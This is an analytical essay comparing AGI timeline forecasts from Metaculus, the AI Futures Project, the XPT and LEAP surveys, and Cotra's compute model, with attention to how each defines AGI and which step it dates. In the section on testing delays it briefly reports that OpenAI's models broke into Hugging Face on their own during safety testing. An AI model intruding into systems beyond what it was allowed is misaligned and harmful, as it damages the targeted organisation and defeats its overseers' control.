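By April 2026, AI Futures Project had reversed direction and moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians, along with their dates for the Automated Coder, about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's AGI median became roughly mid-2029 and Lifland's roughly mid-2033. The group also tracks how fast real events are going compared with *AI 2027*. In April it used a pace of roughly 65% of the scenario's, and by August its estimate was 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

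The Metaculus crowd's forecasts also moved earlier. Longterm Wiki recorded the strong question's median as September 2032 on 15 March, and by October it was 8 November 2030. The weak question's median moved seven months earlier.

The modellers' biggest change followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this only even odds of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

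Their main evidence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 80% of a doubling if speedups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

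They then estimated the date of the new milestone in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also used the existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the median moved later.

The filtered result deserves the least trust because it discards more than 96% of the simulated futures and relies on those that were least likely under the model. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. The group discussed several possible errors in the model but could not settle on one. The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, and most of them also point to 2027.

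Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought many people who moved their dates after the METR report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working.

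Metaculus's latest medians predate the METR report, so they can't show whether the crowd reacted the same way. The group's November forecasts, like its August ones, leave out deliberate slowdowns.

### The gaps in years

The table below compares each forecast with the strong question at about the same time. If a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as Lifland does with his own past forecasts.

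| Period | Strong question | Compute modellers | Gap | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2022 | mid-2057 | Cotra 2050 | 7 years earlier | – | – |
| October 2022 | 2040 | Cotra 2040 | none | 2060 | 20 years later |
| 2023 | October 2031 | Direct Approach 2036, Davidson 2043 | 5 to 12 years later | – | – |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | 2 years earlier to 1 later | – | – |
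| Autumn 2025 | June 2033 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 | 3 years earlier to 2 later | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | August 2032 | Kokotajlo mid-2029, Lifland mid-2033 | 3 years earlier to 1 later | 2047 if AGI comes before 2100 | 15 years later |

Since early 2025, the Metaculus median has stayed between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, even as all three moved later by two years or more and then earlier again. METR's eight-parameter model, which put near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032, fits the same range. These forecasts have converged since 2023, but they come from a small number of modellers and from Metaculus users who follow the same news and can read the modellers' forecasts.

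Some of the convergence also comes from the forecasts getting shorter, since two medians can't be twenty years apart when everybody expects AGI within a decade. A reader of the August update suggested comparing the years remaining until AGI in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts by their ratio instead of their difference. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about five years away and Lifland's about nine, a ratio of 1.8. After the April update, they were a little over three and a little over seven years away. The difference was still four years, but the ratio had grown to 2.2. Lifland replied that ratios can mislead too, since forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same preparations, but he agreed that the lasting disagreement was somewhat concerning.

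Without the condition in the LEAP question, the superforecasters have not converged with the Metaculus crowd, whether the gap is measured in years or as a ratio of waiting times. Their overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in the mid-2050s, about 22 years later than the crowd's spring 2026 median on the strong question. The gap was 20 years in October 2022. The superforecasters expected to wait about twice as long as the crowd in 2022, and now expect to wait more than three times as long even with the condition left in. LEAP's stricter definition of AGI probably accounts for part of this.

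The gap between the experts and the crowd has grown more than the gap between the superforecasters and the crowd. In the XPT, the experts' median was 2046, six years after the strong question's. In LEAP it was 2050, a gap of 18 years even with the condition. The change of definition affects this comparison too, and LEAP used a different and much larger panel of experts.

LEAP's members may now expect AGI sooner than the dates they gave. In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster predicted that the longest software task AI could do with 80% reliability would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Mythos preview had already passed three hours when the survey closed. Members who saw a year's expected progress arrive by May might well have moved their AGI dates earlier, but no later LEAP figure shows whether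 they did.

### How wide the forecasts remained

The quartiles of the Metaculus forecasts have moved closer together in years:

| Snapshot | Question | Lower to upper quartile | Width | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Weak | 2029 – 2059 | 30 years | 15 years |
| Turn of 2024–25 | Weak | September 2025 – October 2029 | 4 years | 2 years |
| December 2024 | Strong | July 2027 – April 2043 | 16 years | 7 years |
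| February 2025 | Strong | October 2026 – April 2038 | 11.5 years | 5 years |
| October 2025 | Strong | October 2028 – June 2045 | 17 years | 7.5 years |
| By October 2026 | Strong | March 2028 – October 2036 | 8.5 years | just over 4 years |

In every row, the crowd's range is about twice as wide as the time left until its median date. The range narrowed when the median came closer and widened when it moved away. Relative to the time left, Metaculus users are hardly more certain about strong AGI now than they were about weak AGI in 2021.

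By October 2026, the crowd's interquartile range ended in October 2036, earlier than most experts expected AGI. The LEAP experts' lower quartile was 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. A year earlier, the crowd's upper quartile was June 2045, and the two ranges overlapped by about six years.

Metaculus's medians also seem inconsistent with one another. Users separately forecast how long superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will take to follow weak AGI. Their latest median is 28 months, but the medians for weak and strong AGI are 38 months apart, which seems to imply that superintelligence will arrive before a system that merely meets the strong criteria. A year earlier the mismatch was much larger, with a median of 33 months for superintelligence and 68 months between weak and strong AGI. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and only about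 360 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for the strong AGI one. Still, a reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* complained of the same problem in 2023.

### "Fifty years to five"

80,000 Hours describes a fall from fifty years to five. The direction is right, but the starting point is hard to match with either Metaculus question. The median on the weak question was about 30 years away at the start of 2020 and 12 years away that August. The median on the strong question was 35 years away in early spring 2022, after drifting later for a year, so it's unlikely to have been fifty years away for long in 2020.

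The word "mean" in the review's caption might explain some of the difference. In February 2021, the weak question's forecast included a 10% chance of a wait longer than a century. If those waits were just over a century and the remaining probability was spread evenly between the known points, the mean would have been about 2052, compared with a median of 2036. The same forecast could then have been reported as 15 years away in one article and 31 in another.

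How far the strong median fell depends on the month chosen as the end point. It was about 35 years away in early 2022, seven in December 2024 and five in February 2025. It rose to seven and a half that October, then fell to a little over four by October 2026.

When forecasts are given as "years away", the change between them also includes the time that passed, not only any change of opinion. One XPT team wrote that AI researchers' timelines had shortened by about eight years between surveys in 2016 and 2022, because the median had gone from 45 years away to 37. But the median date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, and the other six were the time between the surveys.

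The Decoder similarly conflates two periods when it reports that the crowd had "again" moved its date about 25 years earlier within a year. The date for the strong question did move that far in a year, from mid-2057 to October 2031. The date for the weak question took three years to move as far, and only about 17 years of that change came in the last year.

In the discussion of Leong's post, a reader fitted a straight line to the strong question's history and found that the expected date was falling by 5.5 years per year. If that trend continued, the expected date would meet the current date, and AGI would arrive, on 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts made since the start of 2022, the expected date was falling by 16 years per year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. In late October 2025, after both dates had passed, the median was June 2033.

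## What each question counts as AGI

The forecasters behind these gaps were dating at least seven different events:

| Forecast | Event |
|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | One AI system passes four tests, on conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and a video game |
| Strong AGI question | One AI system passes four harder tests, on conversation, assembling a model car, exam questions and programming |
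| XPT "advanced AI" | One AI system passes four tests, on conversation, exam questions, programming and a video game |
| XPT Bostrom question | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists |
| LEAP's AGI | More than half the panel agrees that an affordable commercial system outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work |
| Cotra's TAI | Software has at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution |
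| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |

A laboratory could run the tests in the Metaculus questions and the XPT list. The Bostrom and LEAP questions depend on what particular people conclude. Nobody could confirm TAI until the world had changed. Whether a system counts as an Automated Coder depends on a preference inside a company, which outsiders can only guess at.

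Some forecasts include no definition of AGI. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report 2026*, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anybody will grade it. Benaich grades a prediction on all its conditions rather than the easiest one, but "AGI 2027" has none. Under his rule, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong.

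### The Metaculus conditions in late 2026

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text of the weak question, and Manifold has the text of the strong one on its mirror market. Both questions are still open in the latest Metaculus listing from 2026. AI has met some of the conditions, but several are hard to judge:

| Question | Condition | Met by late 2026? |
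|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Not shown |
| Weak | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Almost certainly |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on a full SAT mathematics section, using images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score yes, training limit doubtful |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | Unclear |
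| Strong | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio | Not shown |
| Strong | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Not shown |
| Strong | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Average yes, every subject doubtful |
| Strong | Solve at least 90% of interview-level APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Very probably |

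A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun whose meaning is clear only to someone who knows a little about the world. In "the piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano. Replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one large set of these schemas in 2023, and developers have released much stronger models since.

GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is now harder to meet. Companies train their models on a large share of the public web, which probably contains many more than ten, and they rarely publish their training data. A model that can solve far harder mathematics may therefore fail this condition on a technicality.

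*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for AI because a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. The 100-hour limit allows 21.6 million frames of play at 60 frames a second, while Atari researchers have commonly allowed their systems 200 million, or about 926 hours. A trader who bet against Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this game as one of two reasons. But in late 2025 the 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of April 2026 for a system that could learn the game in less than 30 minutes, so they did not expect the 100-hour limit to be an obstacle for long.

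### A contest that no longer exists

The Turing test is probably the requirement now keeping the weak question from resolving. The Loebner Prize was a contest for programs that tried to pass as people, and nobody ever won its silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes the format of the finals. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool two of the four judges to win silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest.

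The writer considers the Turing test the hardest of the weak question's conditions because it is the only adversarial one. If a program has a weak point, judges can direct all their questions at it. The program also has to hide some of its abilities, since giving the exact population of Norway would make it sound like a machine. Judges can also identify a commercial model by asking about something it refuses to discuss, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and recognising the standard refusal.

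Luck also affects the result. If a program imitates a person so well that each judge can only guess, it has a 50% chance of fooling each judge and an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four. It would win three contests in a row only about a third of the time, so anyone deciding whether a system passes "reliably" would have to allow for luck.

The best experimental evidence is a 2025 study, discussed by traders on Manifold, in which participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, a fifth of a Loebner round. The result shows that a language model can imitate a person convincingly for a short time, but it is weak evidence that one could do so under longer questioning by skilled judges.

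Even Metaculus has had trouble resolving questions tied to the missing Loebner Prize contest. In March 2025, it resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as ambiguous. A separate question with 791 forecasters, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed to new predictions with the forecast at 60% and then had to wait for a ruling.

### The model car

The strong question's exam and programming problems are no longer serious tests of ability. The exam covers 57 subjects, and leading models averaged above 90% in 2024. The requirement of 75% in every subject is a bigger problem, because a system that knew virology could fail by disagreeing with the answer key. Researchers who checked the exam that year found errors in more than half of the virology questions they sampled.

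The APPS condition requires the system's first program for each problem to pass every check. There is no recent APPS score, probably because companies aren't interested in the test rather than because their systems lack the ability. Companies now usually publish scores on harder programming tests.

The model car is the clearest remaining gap. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) showed a robot with a five-fingered hand that could tie knots and seal a plastic bag, and said it was still working towards human-level dexterity. According to *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, the same family of models sorted metal brackets for car makers and raised its success rate at packing pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%. These tasks are much shorter than assembling a detailed model by following a manual. Robots already help to build real cars, but Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* describes those machines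 as narrow, with one arm welding the same joint thousands of times.

The condition is less demanding than it sounds, however, because one demonstration is enough. A laboratory robot that usually dropped the parts could meet it by finishing the car once on camera. Progress from 5% to 100% on one task suggests that a developer who wanted to do this could do it quickly. For now, the model car is probably delaying the strong question's resolution more than the Turing test is, although no AI has passed a suitable Turing test either.

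### One system, and somebody to judge it

Both questions require a "single unified software system". It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe its progress and identify objects while playing the game or building the car. Without this requirement, a developer could put a chatbot, a game-playing program and a robot controller behind one menu and call the bundle AGI.

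The clause mattered more in 2020, when researchers usually built a separate system for each kind of task. Today's language models can explain their answers in many subjects. Robotics is still hard to judge because in Google DeepMind's system, one model interprets instructions, plans and talks with people, while another controls the hands. A judge could call this one robot with two parts or two specialised systems, and the question could resolve years earlier if it counts as one robot.

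For the strong question, Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The question can then resolve through a demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The weak question can resolve through a demonstration or a developers' statement, with the same kind of three-person vote if people disagree. Depending on how strict it is, a committee could accept GPT-4.5's successors based on similar tests or wait for somebody to revive the Loebner format.

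The resolution date is the day anyone first publicly described the successful system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster who thinks an existing model will eventually qualify should therefore enter a past date, as some forecasters on the weak question may have done.

The Metaculus date depends partly on whether a developer or a committee chooses to run the tests, since nobody is required to. On Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, which leaves out the robotics condition, one trader thought that existing models might pass the remaining tests if someone trained them for it. This was a guess, but the trader correctly pointed out that a year without an attempt doesn't prove that AI would have failed.

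### Why a list of tests gives a later date

A forecaster can expect AI to meet every condition by the end of 2030 and still expect the whole list to take longer. These probabilities are invented:

| Condition | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour Turing test | 70% | 80% |
| Model car | 60% | 75% |
| Exam and programming scores | 90% | 95% |
| All three, if independent | 38% | 57% |

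If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all three by the end of 2030 is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 38%. Each condition alone has a median of 2030 or earlier, but the median for meeting all three is about late 2032, if the combined probability rises steadily between the two columns.

Treating the three conditions as independent is unrealistic, because faster AI progress would make each more likely to be met. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the probabilities of meeting each condition by the end of 2030 are 95%, 90% and 100%. With slow progress, they are 45%, 30% and 80%. These average to the same 70%, 60% and 90% as before. The chance of meeting all three by then is 86% if progress is fast and 11% if it is slow, for an average of 48%. The median date for meeting all three is soon after 2030 instead of late 2032.

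The strongest possible correlation would raise the figure to 60%, the probability for the model car alone. Meeting every condition can't be more likely than meeting the hardest one, so adding conditions can delay a forecast but can't bring it forward. Requiring a single system to meet them all delays the forecast further. If there is an 80% chance that somebody will combine the three abilities in one system and test it in time, the 48% falls to about 39%.

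Real forecasts show a similar gap. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the median for the strong question was June 2033, four years later. The Turing test in the 2022 question is in some ways harder than the one in the strong question, since all the judges and human contestants must be experts on how AI systems fail. The strong question's other conditions, especially the model car, could explain the gap. But only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, about a tenth as many as had answered the strong one, so some of the gap may come from different forecasters.

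### Harder and easier than transformative AI

People often use the strong AGI question as a stand-in for transformative AI, but either event could happen first.

AI could transform the world without satisfying Metaculus's strong AGI question, which would then stay open. Cotra decided in 2022 that automating AI research would probably be enough for TAI, and a system can do that work without building a model Ferrari or pretending to be human. Hadshar also quotes her point that AI could be transformative while complementing human workers rather than replacing them.

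A system could also satisfy the strong question without transforming anything. Apart from the model car, the longest test takes two hours, and most of the exam questions take a minute or two. None of the conditions requires a system to run a project for months, recover from its own mistakes or learn a job from colleagues. A system that did short tasks brilliantly but lost track of long ones could pass, and most employers might still be unable to replace a single worker with it. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implied a 76% chance that the market's creator would think it absurd to call the system that passed AGI. The creator's examples of what a general system should be able to do include running a company and developing new medicines. Only seven people had traded, so the price is little evidence of anything beyond the fact that some people have this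 worry.

When the XPT ended, short conversations and exams still looked difficult, and the tests' lack of long projects was the more serious flaw. By late 2026, language models were far ahead of robots, so the risk that the strong question resolves too late has grown. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, while the latest median on the strong question was November 2030. Someone could agree with the project entirely and still enter 2030 on Metaculus, because the strong question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may therefore reflect a disagreement about robots, or no disagreement at all.

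### The XPT did not use Metaculus's definition

The XPT replaced the strong question's robotics condition, the model car, with *Montezuma's Revenge* from the weak question. It kept versions of the strong question's other three conditions. 80,000 Hours nevertheless treats the XPT's definition and the strong question's as identical.

Hadshar describes the XPT list as harder than the weak question and easier than the strong one. That ranking is reasonable but not guaranteed, since the strong question doesn't include the video game. If AI assembled the model car before it learned the game within 100 hours, the strong question could resolve first. In late 2026 that order seems unlikely, because forecasters expected AI to master the game soon while robots still lacked human dexterity.

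### Four thresholds for the same superforecasters

The best evidence that wording matters comes from the survey after the XPT, in which the same people answered questions about AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can replace human labour, and about very fast economic growth. The growth question used the term TAI, but its definition differs from Cotra's. It required world output to exceed the previous annual peak by more than 15%, so a rebound from a slump would not count. At 15% annual growth, the world economy would double every five years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%.

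From the figures in Hadshar, the superforecasters' forecasts for 2070 are roughly as follows:

| Event | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|
| A system passes the XPT's four tests | over 50% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 43% |
| AGI as the survey defined it | 13% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% |

The XPT's median for the four tests was 2060, so the chance by 2070 must be above 50%. The Bostrom figure is based on an assumed straight-line rise in probability from 21% in 2050 to 74.9% in 2100. Depending on how "AGI" is defined, these people's forecasts imply that the odds of it arriving by 2070 are better than even or about one in eight.

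The comparison is imperfect because all 78 superforecasters who completed the survey answered its AGI question, but only about 30 of them had answered the Bostrom question in the tournament. The survey also had no teamwork or rewards, which might have changed people's answers.

One question appeared in both the tournament and the survey, which helps to separate these effects. Superforecasters gave a median chance of growth above 15% in some year by 2100 of 2.75% in the tournament (34 people) and 3% in the survey (78 people). The larger group and different setting made almost no difference when the wording stayed the same, so the change in wording probably explains most of the fall from over 50% to 13%. This check is less reassuring for experts, whose median on the growth question fell from 16.9% to 10%. The AI specialists' median fell from 25% among five people to 5% among 23.

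ChatGPT's release can't explain the low figures either. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, during a survey that ran from November to February. If it impressed later respondents, it should have raised their forecasts. The organisers don't report early and late answers separately, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The experts saw less distance between AGI and very fast growth:

| Group | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
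|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The last two columns can't both be right. The probability by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability by 2070, but the AI specialists' figure for 2100 was a third of their figure for 2070. The survey used the label "transformative AI" for the forecast to 2070 and described the growth directly for the forecast to 2100. Respondents may have reacted to the label more than to the definition beneath it.

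People also expressed confidence inconsistently. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would "arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. People didn't have to give a number for the agreement question, and they may have read it as asking whether AGI was a serious possibility. They may also have been thinking of a less demanding kind of AGI than the survey defined.

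These contradictions are a good reason not to take any one of the survey's percentages very seriously. The difference between 3% and 3.8% could easily be noise, but the fall from over 50% to 13% is far too large to be noise.

### What the panel would say

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, had a subtler problem with wording. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI would outperform any human software engineer. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

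The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the answers were predicted shares of the panel's votes, which can differ from the probabilities panellists believe. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress an 11% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% will if progress is slower. The expected share is then 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 15%, or about 23%. A panellist who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer if they thought the chance was 23%.

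After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the best match. We still can't tell from the average what respondents believed. Some may have entered their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one panellist admitted doing, so the average mixes answers to two different questions.

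The institute asked about the panel's vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can count votes and score forecasts against them. Critics suggested asking panellists for both their own probability and a prediction of the vote, which would take longer but keep the two separate.

Readers also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make a cup of coffee. Panellists who expected much less had no lower option, so a vote for "slow" could mean anything from that scenario to almost no progress. The institute replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and agreed to make this clear when presenting the results.

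In its 2026 question on AGI, LEAP avoids the main mistake by asking directly for a probability and a year. But the event being forecast is still more than half of the panel agreeing that a system qualifies, so a panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2042 and five years of argument about it should answer 2047. The announcement also describes the required performance in two ways. The conditions require a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote from the Forecasting Research Institute describes the event as outperforming "top human performance" on most non-physical work. The best person in a field is a much higher standard than someone in the top tenth, so a reader who saw only the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more capable system.

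## Whether the date is for affordable compute, a working system or its use

Two forecasters can agree on what an AI system must be able to do and still give dates decades apart, because one is dating the moment somebody could pay to train it and the other is dating its effect on the economy. Several things have to happen in between, and the forecasts compared so far stop at different points along the way:

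| Step | Forecasts that date it |
|---|---|
| Somebody can pay for the computation | Cotra's 2020 model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach |
| A company has a working system | Automated Coder, superhuman AI researcher |
| The public learns of a tested system | Both Metaculus questions, the XPT's four tests |
| Customers can buy it at a tolerable price | LEAP's AGI, and roughly the AGI in the survey after the XPT |
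| People and companies use it widely | None directly |
| Economic growth changes | "TAI" in the survey after the XPT |

Forecasters sometimes mislabel which step their date refers to. The Direct Approach calculation only estimates when the training run becomes affordable, but Epoch AI, as quoted by Hadshar, described its output as the date when AI reaches human-level performance on a transformative task.

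The questions about tests are more explicit. The strong AGI question, in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The XPT's wording was "trained, tested, and publicly known of". If a company trained a qualifying system and kept it secret for a year, both dates would be a year later. The Automated Coder could arrive during that year without outsiders knowing.

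Testing also takes time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and soaring computing costs were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate new models, just as the models' abilities were getting harder to measure. Companies could respond by delaying releases, or they could shorten this step by releasing models without proper testing. The steps can also overlap. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

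LEAP also requires that AGI cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. If the first capable system cost fifty times as much as a person and its cost halved every year, it would take another 3.3 years to meet this condition, even if its developer sold it from the first day.

### Transformative AI at both ends of the sequence

Cotra's forecast is the hardest to place because her definition and her calculation belong to different steps. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, she said she thinks of transformative AI (TAI) as making the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is growth of about 32% a year, roughly twice the 15% in the XPT survey's definition of TAI.

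She estimates how much computation it would take to train a single model that could cause that growth if people deployed many copies of it everywhere, and then when somebody could afford that computation. Her date is therefore for the first step in the sequence, affordable computation, rather than for the growth in her definition, which comes last.

Comparisons can be very misleading if they label different events "TAI". Cotra's model gives a 78% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2100, while the XPT superforecasters gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year by then. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model gives about 60% when some of its inputs are the superforecasters' own forecasts. Different inputs therefore account for about 18 of the 75 percentage points between the two forecasts.

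The other 57 points cover everything between affordable computation and very fast growth. They also include any doubts the superforecasters had about how much computation TAI needs, because the exercise kept Cotra's estimates of that. The split is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent disagreement was not about how soon computation would get cheap.

The same exercise gives a median affordability date of about 2080, 20 years after the superforecasters expected a system to pass the XPT's four tests. A working system can't come before anyone can afford to train it, so the two dates must refer to different systems. The superforecasters presumably thought passing the tests would take much less computation than Cotra estimated TAI would need.

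### How Cotra read her own curve

Cotra warned that her affordability curve would be wrong in different directions at different dates. She expected it to overstate the chance of TAI in the very short term, such as in 2025. A company that could afford the computation might still lack the datasets, or still have to make the system robust and satisfy regulators, with only a few years to do so.

She expected the curve to understate the chance of TAI in the long term, such as by 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to it by then. For dates about 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which effect would be larger and used the curve as a rough estimate.

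Hadshar applies this caution to particular years, saying that the curve overstates the chance for 2030, roughly matches it for 2050 and understates it for 2100. That is a little firmer than what Cotra wrote in 2020, when 2030 was at the edge of the range in which she didn't know whether the curve was too high or too low. She used the curve in that range because she didn't know, which is a weak reason, since it could still have been wrong by a lot.

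Cotra told the interviewer she thought this error was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within the model, whose estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing that range takes about 40 years, much longer than a five-year delay for data and testing.

Holden Karnofsky writes that, besides paying for computation, a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the important task. That is easy when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it may be extremely hard when the task is scientific research, where a single attempt can take months. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky still leans towards thinking that the model's dates are too late, but he keeps his own estimates close to them to err on the side of caution.

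A modeller could also include such obstacles in the curve itself. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra released the model, a reviewer argues that people who consider data the main bottleneck can still use the model. They would start with a much higher compute requirement and have it fall as fast as they expect data collection to improve. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the model can only represent computation. But the resulting date would include the wait for data, so it would no longer be the date when compute becomes affordable, and adding a separate delay for data would count the same obstacle twice.

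Cotra's 2020 curve gave TAI an 8% chance by 2030. That will look too low if AI companies automate AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, because by 2022 Cotra thought automating AI research would probably be enough for TAI. In that case, the delays she worried about may still have been real, but her underestimate of algorithmic progress would have mattered more.

### An example with delays

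Suppose five years are equally likely to be the first in which somebody can afford the training run. The sooner the money is available, the less time developers have had to collect data and build training environments, so preparing and finishing the run takes four years in the earliest case and one year in the latest two. Testing and announcing the system takes another year, and widespread use comes ten years after that. All of these numbers are invented:

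| Run affordable | Working system | Public announcement | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 2036 | 2038 | 2039 | 2049 |
| 2044 | 2045 | 2046 | 2056 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2062 | 2072 |

Each row has a 20% chance, so the median is in the middle row. The median date is 2036 for an affordable run, 2038 for a working system, 2039 for an announcement and 2049 for widespread use. A forecaster could truthfully give any of these dates without changing their beliefs, depending on which event they were asked about.

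The probabilities for a fixed year differ even more. This forecaster gives each of the first three events a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2040, and gives widespread use no chance. The superforecasters' answers on the four tests and on economic growth differ in a similar way, so it is consistent to expect AI to pass the tests decades before it transforms the economy.

Uncertainty about a delay can move the median even if the average delay stays the same. If widespread use is equally likely to take five years or fifteen, the average is still ten, but the median date moves from 2049 to 2051. Medians, unlike averages, generally don't add up across steps, so a forecaster can't just add the median length of each step to Cotra's median.

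### When a cheaper route comes first

The correction can also make the date earlier. A developer might write some abilities into the program by hand, or combine several specialised models, and so avoid the single enormous training run. In the interview, Cotra gave both as reasons TAI might come before her affordability date. Cold Takes adds that researchers might train an AI to learn more efficiently, which would make all its later training cheaper.

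Suppose the example also includes a 30% chance that somebody finds a much cheaper route that produces a working system in 2033. If so, the system arrives by whichever route is faster. In the earliest row that is still the original route, which produces a system in 2032, but in every other row the date becomes 2033. The median for a working system falls from 2038 to 2035, a year before the median date for affording the original run.

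In the example, the cheaper route has a 30% chance, but any chance above one in six would bring the median to 2035. Without that route, the probability of a working system by the end of 2035 is 40%, and each percentage point of probability on the route adds 0.6 points.

The effect on the whole curve matches Cotra's caution quite closely:

| By the end of | Original run affordable | Working system by either route |
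|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0% |
| 2036 | 60% | 58% |
| 2050 | 80% | 86% |

The affordability curve is too high at first because the delays matter most when compute becomes affordable early, before developers have had time to prepare. It is roughly accurate in the middle, then too low later, because the cheaper route matters most when the original run would have stayed unaffordable for decades.

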